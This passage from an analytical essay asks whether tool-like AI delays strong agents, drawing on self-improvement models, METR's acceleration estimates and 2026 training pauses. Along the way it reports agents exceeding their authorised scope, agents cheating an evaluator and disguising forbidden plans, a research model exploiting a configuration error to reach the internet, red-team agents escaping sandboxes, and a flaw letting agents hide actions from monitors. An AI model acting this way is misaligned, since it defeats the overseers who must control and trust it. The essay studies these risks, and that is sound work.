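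Laboratories might also make a lot of progress without solving the problem. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI is incremental, as researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Major new ideas, such as the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. If this is right, people could keep supplying the rare ideas while loops and weak agents did most of the other work.

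### Long tasks and wanting

A project that lasts for months is harder to divide into separate questions. Results change the plan, and whoever manages the project has to keep it moving toward its aim. Nate Soares argued in 2023 that an AI able to do this would have to want things. He used "want" in a behaviourist sense, in which a system wants an outcome if it keeps bringing that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whether or not it has feelings.

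Soares argued that nobody can foresee everything that will go wrong in a long task, so to succeed, a system must repeatedly notice that it has gone off course and find another way to the outcome. Doing this reliably is what he means by wanting. He concluded that it would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, for AI to become good at long tasks without wanting more in this sense.

In the discussion that followed, one critic asked for predictions that could distinguish this theory from others, and offered his own. He gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI could write novels that readers would like at least as often as a random novel from an American bookshop. If it could, he was 85% confident that a system about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. He expected most agency in practice to come from software that prompts a model to plan, criticise, act and summarise, rather than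 from the model itself. Another participant objected that nobody knew how to measure whether a system was "tool-like", so the important half of the prediction was hard to test. The critic thought polling researchers could settle it.

A different reply was that the answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A calculator inside a profit-maximising machine is still a calculator, even though the whole machine is pursuing a goal. In AlphaEvolve, for example, the complete loop wants a high score by Soares's definition, because it keeps searching after thousands of bad suggestions, but the language model inside it can simply answer each prompt. The loop can overcome only obstacles that editing the program can overcome, so it cannot stop an operator from switching it off, even if that would lower the final score.

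*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proposes the same boundary for more general systems, putting a goalless predictor inside software that people can audit. This design answers Soares only if such software can manage long projects well, which Bengio's team has not shown.

Soares's argument is much stronger when developers train a single model to finish long tasks in an open environment. The model may run into a spending limit, a missing permission or a monitor that blocks its actions, and training that rewards success can teach it to get around those obstacles too. In 2026, laboratories' agents exceeded their authorised scope while working on bounded tasks, which is evidence that a system can be dangerously persistent without having a goal that outlasts its assignment.

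Wanting an outcome only until a task ends differs from having lasting goals, but the difference shrinks as tasks get longer. An agent that spends an afternoon fixing a bug has little reason to care what happens next month, but one that spends a year building a better successor has to pursue the same aim all year, and switching it off partway through would prevent it from succeeding. Such an agent would be strongly agentic in the most important respects even if it stopped when the task ended.

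A laboratory could try to run the same project without such an agent. It could store the plan and results in a shared record, ask a model for one decision at a time, and let people or ordinary software control which decisions are carried out. AlphaEvolve works this way, but only because a single score is enough to guide it. Without such a score, the model would have to work out from the record, at each call, why the project had taken its present course, and some of the understanding that a continuing researcher builds up might never be written down. Ngo raises this objection to dividing intellectual work into services. Larger records would reduce the problem but might not remove it.

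OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. OpenAI could build it as a tool that proposes questions for people to accept or reject, or as an agent that picks a question and works on it for months. The agent would save OpenAI's researchers more time.

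## How much AI research tools shorten the delay

Suppose that strong agents would take another ten years at the past pace of research. Tools that doubled the pace would bring them in five years, and tools that made it 10% faster would bring them in about nine. The deferral argument holds in both cases, but the delays are very different. The pace may also change along the way. It could rise as better AI does more of the research, or fall as improvements become harder to find.

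### When AI speeds up its own improvement

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who study how automation could speed up AI research, weigh these two effects against each other in a simple model. The model tracks *software efficiency*, which rises as developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. If a new training method reaches last year's level with half the computing power, efficiency has doubled. The model also tracks *cumulative research effort*, which is all the research done so far. The number *r* is how many times efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort doubles.

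If *S* is efficiency and *E* is cumulative effort, then *S* grows in proportion to *E*^*r*. Doubling *S* means multiplying *E* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before. But if AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the effort per month, because the same computers can now do twice as much AI work. The time for each doubling, compared with the last, is therefore

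2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

This is about 0.79 when *r* is 1.5, and about 1.35 when *r* is 0.7. If the first doubling takes six months, the next four go like this:

| *r* | Months for each of five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3, 2.4 | 20 |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 | 59 |

Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. Even if progress slows, automation can shorten the delay, because it may make the first few doublings much faster than people could manage alone.

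The model assumes that *r* stays constant, which can't be true forever. At 1.5, the time per doubling shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 29 months. The model also assumes that no step needs people any longer, and that twice the efficiency gives twice the useful research. Its most disputed assumption is that the AI researchers always have enough computing power for their experiments.

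### Estimates on both sides of one

When research effort grows at a steady rate, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make a rough estimate of *r* by assuming that efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year. They base the assumption about effort on staff numbers and computing power for experiments, which have both grown about that fast. This gives *r* = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, which is the border between acceleration and fading.

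They also list other estimates of how fast efficiency grows, from 1.5 to 10 times a year. Assuming the same growth in effort, these estimates imply an *r* between about 0.4 and 2.1. They aren't fully comparable, since some cover only pretraining and others cover all of training, but the range is far too wide to show whether progress would speed up or slow down.

Research effort is just as hard to measure. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort has grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, but efficiency hasn't, *r* is lower than 1.

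Older technologies give some reason for caution, because steady progress in fields from farming to semiconductors has required more and more research. Cunningham and colleagues report that historical studies of software, including one by Eth and Davidson, found that past discoveries alone don't speed up later ones enough for progress to accelerate. Any acceleration would have to come from using AI to do some of the research.

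### Waiting for experiments

AI researchers would be of limited use without computers to run experiments on. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

To see how much this matters, suppose that doubling the AI labour, with experimental computing held fixed, multiplies research effort by 2^*a*, where *a* is between 0 and 1. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

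2^(1/*r* − *a*)

times as long as the last. With *r* at 1.5 and *a* at 1, this is the earlier 0.79. If *a* is only 0.5, it becomes 1.12 and progress fades. Acceleration requires *a* to be greater than 1/*r*, or about 0.67 in this example. If laboratories run so short of computing power that extra ideas simply wait in a queue, *a* falls toward 0.

The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers can replace experimental computing, using changes in the relative prices of the two. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the results were inconclusive.

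More efficient algorithms also make experiments cheaper, which would loosen the limit if small experiments reliably showed what works in large models. They may not. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that improvements to pretraining have raised efficiency by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scales but only 1.5 times at small ones. They illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

ability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

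where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is the computing power for training. With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer buys more chips.

In practice, developers are buying chips quickly, and better AI earns them money to buy more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found no evidence that limits on computing power, data or algorithms would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. But METR changed its view of these limits several times as it learned more, and it says it isn't confident in the conclusion.

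### How strong the loop is now

People still do much of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how much each improvement in AI adds to research effort. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. Their condition for acceleration that sustains itself without more people or computing power is

*r* × *e* × 6.5 > 1,

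where *e* is the proportional gain in research effort from one extra point on the index, and 6.5 is their estimate of how strongly the index responds to efficiency. With *r* at 1, *e* has to exceed about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its coding agent in February 2025. If AI made no difference to productivity then and multiplies it by four now, as Anthropic's staff estimated in the spring, each point has added about 9%, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. At 15% a point, the staff would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the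 loop doesn't yet sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

But their conclusion depends on *r*. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, *r* is about 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a 9% gain would exceed it. If efficiency has grown 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to about 18%.

The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), is more skeptical and thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That gap is much larger than the one between 9% and 15%, but a lower estimate of today's productivity gain could explain much of the difference. If those 16 points made researchers 1.5 times as productive instead of four times, each point added only about 2.5%, and the loop would need to be about six times stronger.

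Naam also argued that AI could automate only short pieces of research, and that further progress would need exponentially more money and computing power. Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that AI progress has accelerated but calculate that each unit of it costs more than the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees with the skeptics and expects models to improve at AI research as they did at mathematics, where they went from failing at four-digit sums to solving famous problems in about three years. The comparison is encouraging for research with a clear score, but AI research can require experiments on thousands of chips, which proofs do not, so limited computing power could still slow it down.

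### Is Anthropic moving twice as fast?

A developer's own rate of progress is more direct evidence, and in 2026 the dispute at Anthropic was over whether that rate had doubled. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its progress substantially but had less than doubled it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which read both versions, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

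In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report published with the model, still found no sustained twofold acceleration. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the card's estimate as at least 1.5 times. That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said progress had become drastically faster and called on the industry to slow down. The two statements can be reconciled, since even a 1.5-fold speed-up fits three years of progress into two.

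METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

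The result depends heavily on which models and tests go into it. The system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, had reported 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic hasn't released. Without them, the trend can look like a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared rather than a lasting acceleration, which may be why Naam saw no acceleration in September. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

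Faster progress also isn't enough to show that AI caused it. METR is confident that Anthropic didn't speed up by increasing its training compute faster than before, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025, and that progress before then may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

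### More work than results

Other measures suggest much larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to around $600 in late August.

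Spending measures what goes into research and not what comes out. The staff ratings came from informal polls, which METR considers very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Even an accurate count of finished code can mislead. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code a day as they did in 2024, but if coding took 40% of a research cycle and became eight times faster, the whole cycle would speed up by only

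1 / (0.6 + 0.4/8) ≈ 1.5.

In a 2026 study of software development, Demirer, Musolff and Yang likewise found that AI raised coding activity far more than it raised releases. Releases are closer to what users want, though a company can improve a product without releasing more versions. Neither measures how fast a laboratory discovers better ways to train AI.

METR tested discovery more directly with a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that a further 1% took a person about 16 hours. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a highly optimised version. The Decoder reports that agents had made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples, because agents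 have so far mostly found the low-hanging fruit. The test measures what agents achieve alone, but Anthropic's staff told METR that most of their speed-up comes from AI assisting people.

The data in Naam's November follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, have the same limitation. He found that the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than prominent forecasts implied. This is good evidence against simply extending METR's time horizons to real work. But a researcher who checks and corrects a model's work can benefit from a model that often fails when working alone.

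### Years off the delay

METR's estimates allow a rough answer for the ten-year example. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. Strong agents would then arrive in 8.3 years without the tools and in 5 with them. The same calculation for METR's other two figures gives:

| Pace compared with the past | Years without AI's help | Years with it | Years saved |
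|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 9.4 | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 times | 8.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 3 times | 7.1 | 3.3 | 3.8 |

These figures assume the pace stays constant from now on. If the loop strengthens, the delay will be shorter, and some forecasters already expect that. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes how Christiano and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised their predictions after METR's report, with Christiano expecting very rapid progress very soon.

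The figures also depend on the assumption that progress toward strong agents speeds up as much as progress on well-specified tasks. Cunningham and colleagues warn that one could speed up more than the other. AI might become much better at improving algorithms, where a program can check the result, without improving as fast at work that is harder to score. Managing a project for months is harder to score, so strong agents could take longer to build than the benchmarks suggest. But a narrow system might discover a way for models to learn from far less data, and the broader abilities could then catch up quickly.

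## Whether the delay helps safety work and governance

How much people can get done before strong agents arrive matters more than how many months they have. The tools that bring strong agents closer could also speed up research on making them safe, so a short delay with good tools might help as much as a long one without them.

### Twelve months instead of thirty-six

Suppose strong agents are 36 months away at today's pace, but tools triple the speed of capability research and cut that to 12 months. If the tools also make safety research *s* times faster, researchers will do as much safety work in that time as they would in 12*s* months at today's pace.

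| Speed of safety research | Work finished in 12 months | Compared with 36 months without tools |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 24 months' worth | a third less |
| 3 times | 36 months' worth | the same |
| 4 times | 48 months' worth | a third more |

The amount of safety work that gets done depends mainly on the ratio between the speeds of the two kinds of research. If both became ten times faster, the same safety work would get done in 3.6 months, except for work that can't be hurried. A test that requires observing an agent for half a year fits into 12 months but not into 3.6.

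The table compares having the tools with having none. Anyone who expected the first transformative systems to be strong agents should count every row as a gain, because on that view researchers would have no time to use such tools before the danger began.

Lawmaking probably speeds up least. If tool-like AI cut the time to strong agents from 36 months to 12, a bill that needs 24 months of drafting, hearings and votes would pass a year after they arrive instead of a year before. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree.

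But governments may work faster once AI alarms them. Christiano guessed in 2023 that a day of policy work was by then worth far more than two days a few years earlier, because AI's capabilities largely determine how governments respond. Events in the autumn of 2026 partly support his guess. Within three months of the attack on Hugging Face, the White House had reached an accord with leading AI companies and had agreed with China on a hotline for reporting incidents. The accord was voluntary, though, and binding law takes longer.

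### Agents that fix alignment failures

Nobody has measured *s* for safety research as a whole, and the most detailed evidence covers one part of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults to fix in small open-weight models. The faults included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

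Each fault had a team of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, and a survey of earlier research that other agents had prepared. Each agent then repeated the same cycle for up to 48 hours:

1. It read the survey and its teammates' results and chose a training method.
2. It described the method in a short paper before seeing any result, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards.
3. A monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's behaviour.
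4. The agent trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip, and a separate program scored it.

As in Anthropic's experiment with weak supervisors, a method's score was the share of a gap it closed, here the gap between the faulty model's score and a perfect one. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of a method's scores on them, so an agent couldn't do well by fixing one symptom. For example, closing half the gap on each of two benchmarks gives 0.5, but closing 90% on one and 10% on the other gives only √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

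For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and almost always in long conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human $150.

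The contest favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas each winning method was the best of roughly 150, and the highest of 150 noisy scores will usually be partly luck. A fairer test would give the humans the same chips and the same 48 hours. A more informative comparison is between 30 runs in which the agents started from a human idea and another 30 in which they chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well, so on problems like these the agents didn't seem to need an expert to choose the direction.

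Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. But the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and a more determined agent would be harder to catch.

In the part of the study closest to the deferral argument, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of a slightly more capable successor, Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet raised the model's score on an audit of all ten faults to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet had been optimising for that same kind of audit, so the score probably overstates the improvement, but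 a weaker model did a useful part of a stronger model's safety training.

### From one kind of work to the whole field

Other studies also suggest that automation can help safety research. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, describe an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak through further training. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe Claude agents that learned to supervise a stronger model and did so far better than two human researchers. They also say that safety research has many more promising directions than people to pursue them, which is a good reason to expect automation to help.

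All three projects came at least partly from Anthropic's fellowship programme, and all three involved problems with a clear score. Chen and colleagues first titled their paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which better matches what they showed.

Gwern's formula for the trading firm shows how much this restriction could matter. Suppose that work with a clear score makes up 30% of safety research and becomes 20 times faster, while the rest stays the same. The whole field then speeds up by

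1 / (0.7 + 0.3/20) ≈ 1.4.

In the worked case, that gives about 17 months' worth of safety work instead of 36. To triple the field's speed, the tools would have to speed up more than two-thirds of its work, no matter how much faster they made that part.

Chen and colleagues themselves expect safety to improve more slowly than capabilities. An agent with 48 hours can try dozens of half-hour training runs, but it can run only one or two tests for a failure that appears only after days of independent work. Slow tests also hold back anyone training an agent to manage projects for months. It would be dangerous if training on short, easily scored tasks quickly led to strong agents with safety problems that appear only in long tests.

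The table also assumes that all finished safety work is good work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that it may not be, even if no AI sabotages the research. If the research fails and everybody knows it, people can still hold the next system back. It is worse if the research is convincing but wrong, as Yudkowsky and Wentworth feared, because developers would then release the system with more confidence than if they had done no research. Bowkis and colleagues expect this mainly in work that is hard to supervise. Chen and colleagues deliberately avoided such work by using benchmarks rather than human judgement to decide what counted as a fix. So the best evidence that AI can speed up safety research comes from the kind of safety research where this error is least likely.

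### When postponing agents makes the jump larger

In 2023 Christiano gave a reason why delaying agents might do harm. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models and very little on turning them into agents. He called the neglected work "dry tinder". If models kept improving while nobody built good agents from them, a small investment could later produce a sudden leap. This unused potential is called an *overhang*.

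Suppose that today's agents can handle one-hour tasks, and that each year better models double the length of task they can handle and steady work on agent software doubles it again. After three years, agents can handle 64-hour tasks. If developers neglect the software for those three years, agents reach only eight hours. But a determined company might then write the missing software in a few months, taking agents from eight hours to 64. With steady work, that increase takes a year and a half, during which researchers can study each generation and regulators can react to it.

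Christiano put rough numbers on the trade. He guessed that bringing progress forward by a day through better agents would win back about half a day later, because somebody would already have done the easy work. He also guessed that a day of safety research is worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful. By the same reasoning, postponing agents by a day gains one day now and loses a fraction *c* of a day later, when each day is worth *v* times as much. The net gain is

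1 − *cv*.

With his guesses of 0.5 and 2, this is exactly zero. He thought *c* could reasonably be from 0 to 0.9, so the result could range from a full day gained to 0.8 of a day lost. He was therefore ambivalent about improving agents. He tentatively guessed that it helped, but he would have hesitated to speed it up deliberately for the sake of safety.

Larks, a pseudonymous writer, made a related argument in 2024 about tools that plan and forecast. An agent that is bad at planning could ask an excellent planning tool what to do next. So the better the tools are when agents arrive, the less time people get with the harmless first agents they had hoped for, which would be clumsy and have no more influence than an ordinary person. Larks added that raising a tool's planning from below human level to slightly above it helps an agent more than it helps people, who could already plan that well.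 Larks saw one possible conclusion as speeding up research on agents and slowing down research on planning tools.

The most obvious reply is that the neglect Christiano described has ended. Companies have spent heavily on agents since 2024, and the agents have improved through many releases. Agents are also built from the same models that do the planning, so Larks's scenario of a clumsy agent with a brilliant adviser is no longer likely. An overhang would matter again if, for example, a law banned agents for ten years and then lapsed, and tools kept improving during the ban. If the law also slowed the most powerful tools, or stayed in force, the jump in agents' abilities would be smaller or wouldn't happen. Christiano said that if existing models could already transform society with the right software around them, the priority should be to slow progress beyond GPT-4.

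People can also use a planning tool to defend themselves, and Larks probably undervalues that. Human planners are slow and expensive, so a tool that plans only as well as they do could still help a government or a safety team a lot.

Christiano's second reason for favouring agents made from language models was that they worked in steps people could read and judge. Some readers disputed this at once because they expected developers to train agents on whole tasks by reinforcement learning, which would reward results and make the reasoning harder to follow. Christiano answered that he was defending better software around models, not that kind of training. Reinforcement learning has since become a very large part of how companies make agents, so his critics better predicted what would be built, and this part of his case is now weaker.

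### Attempts to gain time in 2026

In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to stop training if a model reached a set threshold and the company couldn't be certain the model would be safe. An executive had said that making such promises alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

After the Hugging Face attack, several companies slowed down. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted this with Meta, which was speeding up. Anthropic also paused some of its training. It had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April, according to Fortune (2026), and it cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters.

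In September the company's chief executive asked for much more in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if they had "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of ability and spent it on alignment. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very well, and studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

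If he is right, a period of purely tool-like AI would help safety researchers less than the same period with weak agents, because researchers can't learn how agents misbehave from a system that never acts. Tools would still help with theory, security and new ways of testing. The best time to slow down would be when agents are capable enough to study but too weak to do lasting damage, which resembles Carlsmith's "sweet spot" between his two feedback loops.

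Amodei wanted companies first to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and then to agree on common standards and limits. Finally, he wanted governments to seek agreement with other countries, including authoritarian ones. He did not want training to stop altogether. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he thought the extra time could be used to run AI systems more securely, work on alignment, learn to read what happens inside models, and improve testing. It also reports that he thought companies might need a limited exemption from competition law before they could coordinate.

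Later that month an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The pause is a small example of weak agents helping to prepare for stronger ones.

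They also left work unfinished. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 22 October, METR and the safety group Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the repairs.

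On 30 November Anthropic announced a longer delay of at least six weeks, moving the start of training for its next large model from November to January. It also said it would try a rule of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision.

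The six-week delay adds to the 12 months in the worked case. The 14-day rule would improve the ratio between the two speeds, because it covers only capability research and would let safety researchers use each new model first. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei wants the law to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days.

So far, the time gained is small. If tools make safety research only twice as fast, developers in the worked case would need to add six months to finish as much safety work as they would have done without tools. Anthropic's six-week delay is a quarter of that. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei admitted this will make up some, but by no means all, of the lost time. This is an example of Christiano's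 *c*, because ideas that researchers develop during a pause let them move faster when it ends. Amodei said that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its security by January.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a complete stop. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. He promised that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replied that Amodei gives no reason to think Anthropic would recognise that moment and act on it. thezvi welcomed the proposed audits and outside evaluators but doubted they would have much force, since a company could write risk reports that satisfy the rules without revealing much. He added that evaluators had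 not received the full access companies had promised, partly because the companies were protecting their trade secrets.

OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and called for common standards so that careful companies don't fall behind faster ones. A company that waits six weeks delays the first strong agent by six weeks only if no rival builds one in the meantime.

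## How research capacity spreads to developers who want agents

Even if every leading AI company agreed to build only tools, a smaller company or a government could build a strong agent with a capable model, the knowledge to train it further and enough chips. It could get the model or the knowledge from the leaders by downloading a published model, training on the answers of a leader's model, reading research papers, stealing what it needs or paying for access. The chips are usually harder to get.

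### Open-weight models

An *open-weight* model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can run it, train it further or connect it to software that carries out its suggestions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that users can often easily undo its training to refuse harmful requests. Users who want to turn the model into a more capable agent still have to supply chips, tasks, environments and a way to score attempts.

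Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model on each day from January to late May 2026 with earlier closed models. The open models were about four months behind on average, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This method favors open models, because it counts one as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open model must have a higher central estimate to count, the lag is six months. The true gap may be larger, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

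In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested only cyber skills, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models four months older on narrow tasks. It did less well on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, keeping pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalling. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. If the cause was poor planning, open models may be further behind in the skills strong agents need than their general scores suggest. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, a newer version, six to seven months behind on cyber.

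A single release can make the gap between Chinese and American models look smaller than it is. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May, Amodei put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on important benchmarks. But when the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, they found it significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the newest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

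### Learning from a rival's answers

In *distillation*, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar replies. The developer needs a pretrained model to start from, access to the stronger model and chips for the training.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that by April 2026, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, while about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model. Outsiders can't easily check the accusation or the estimate.

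R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics test. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing power needed for broad ability severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Distilled models may also do better on popular benchmarks than on other work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at cyber tasks.

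If the leading developers sold only tools, the tools' answers would contain no records of an agent at work. A rival could create such records by running a tool inside Tallinn's master program and keeping the successful attempts. A model trained on them would probably still need practice of its own. Epoch AI cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's view that learning to reason in many environments usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, which the rival would have to fund itself.

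### Papers, theft and paid access

A published method gives other developers an idea and evidence that it works. With only limited public information, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. A follower has to work out what the paper omits and then train a new model, and the training run alone might take three months. Papers about tool-like AI would also help developers who build agents, because both kinds of system use many of the same training methods.

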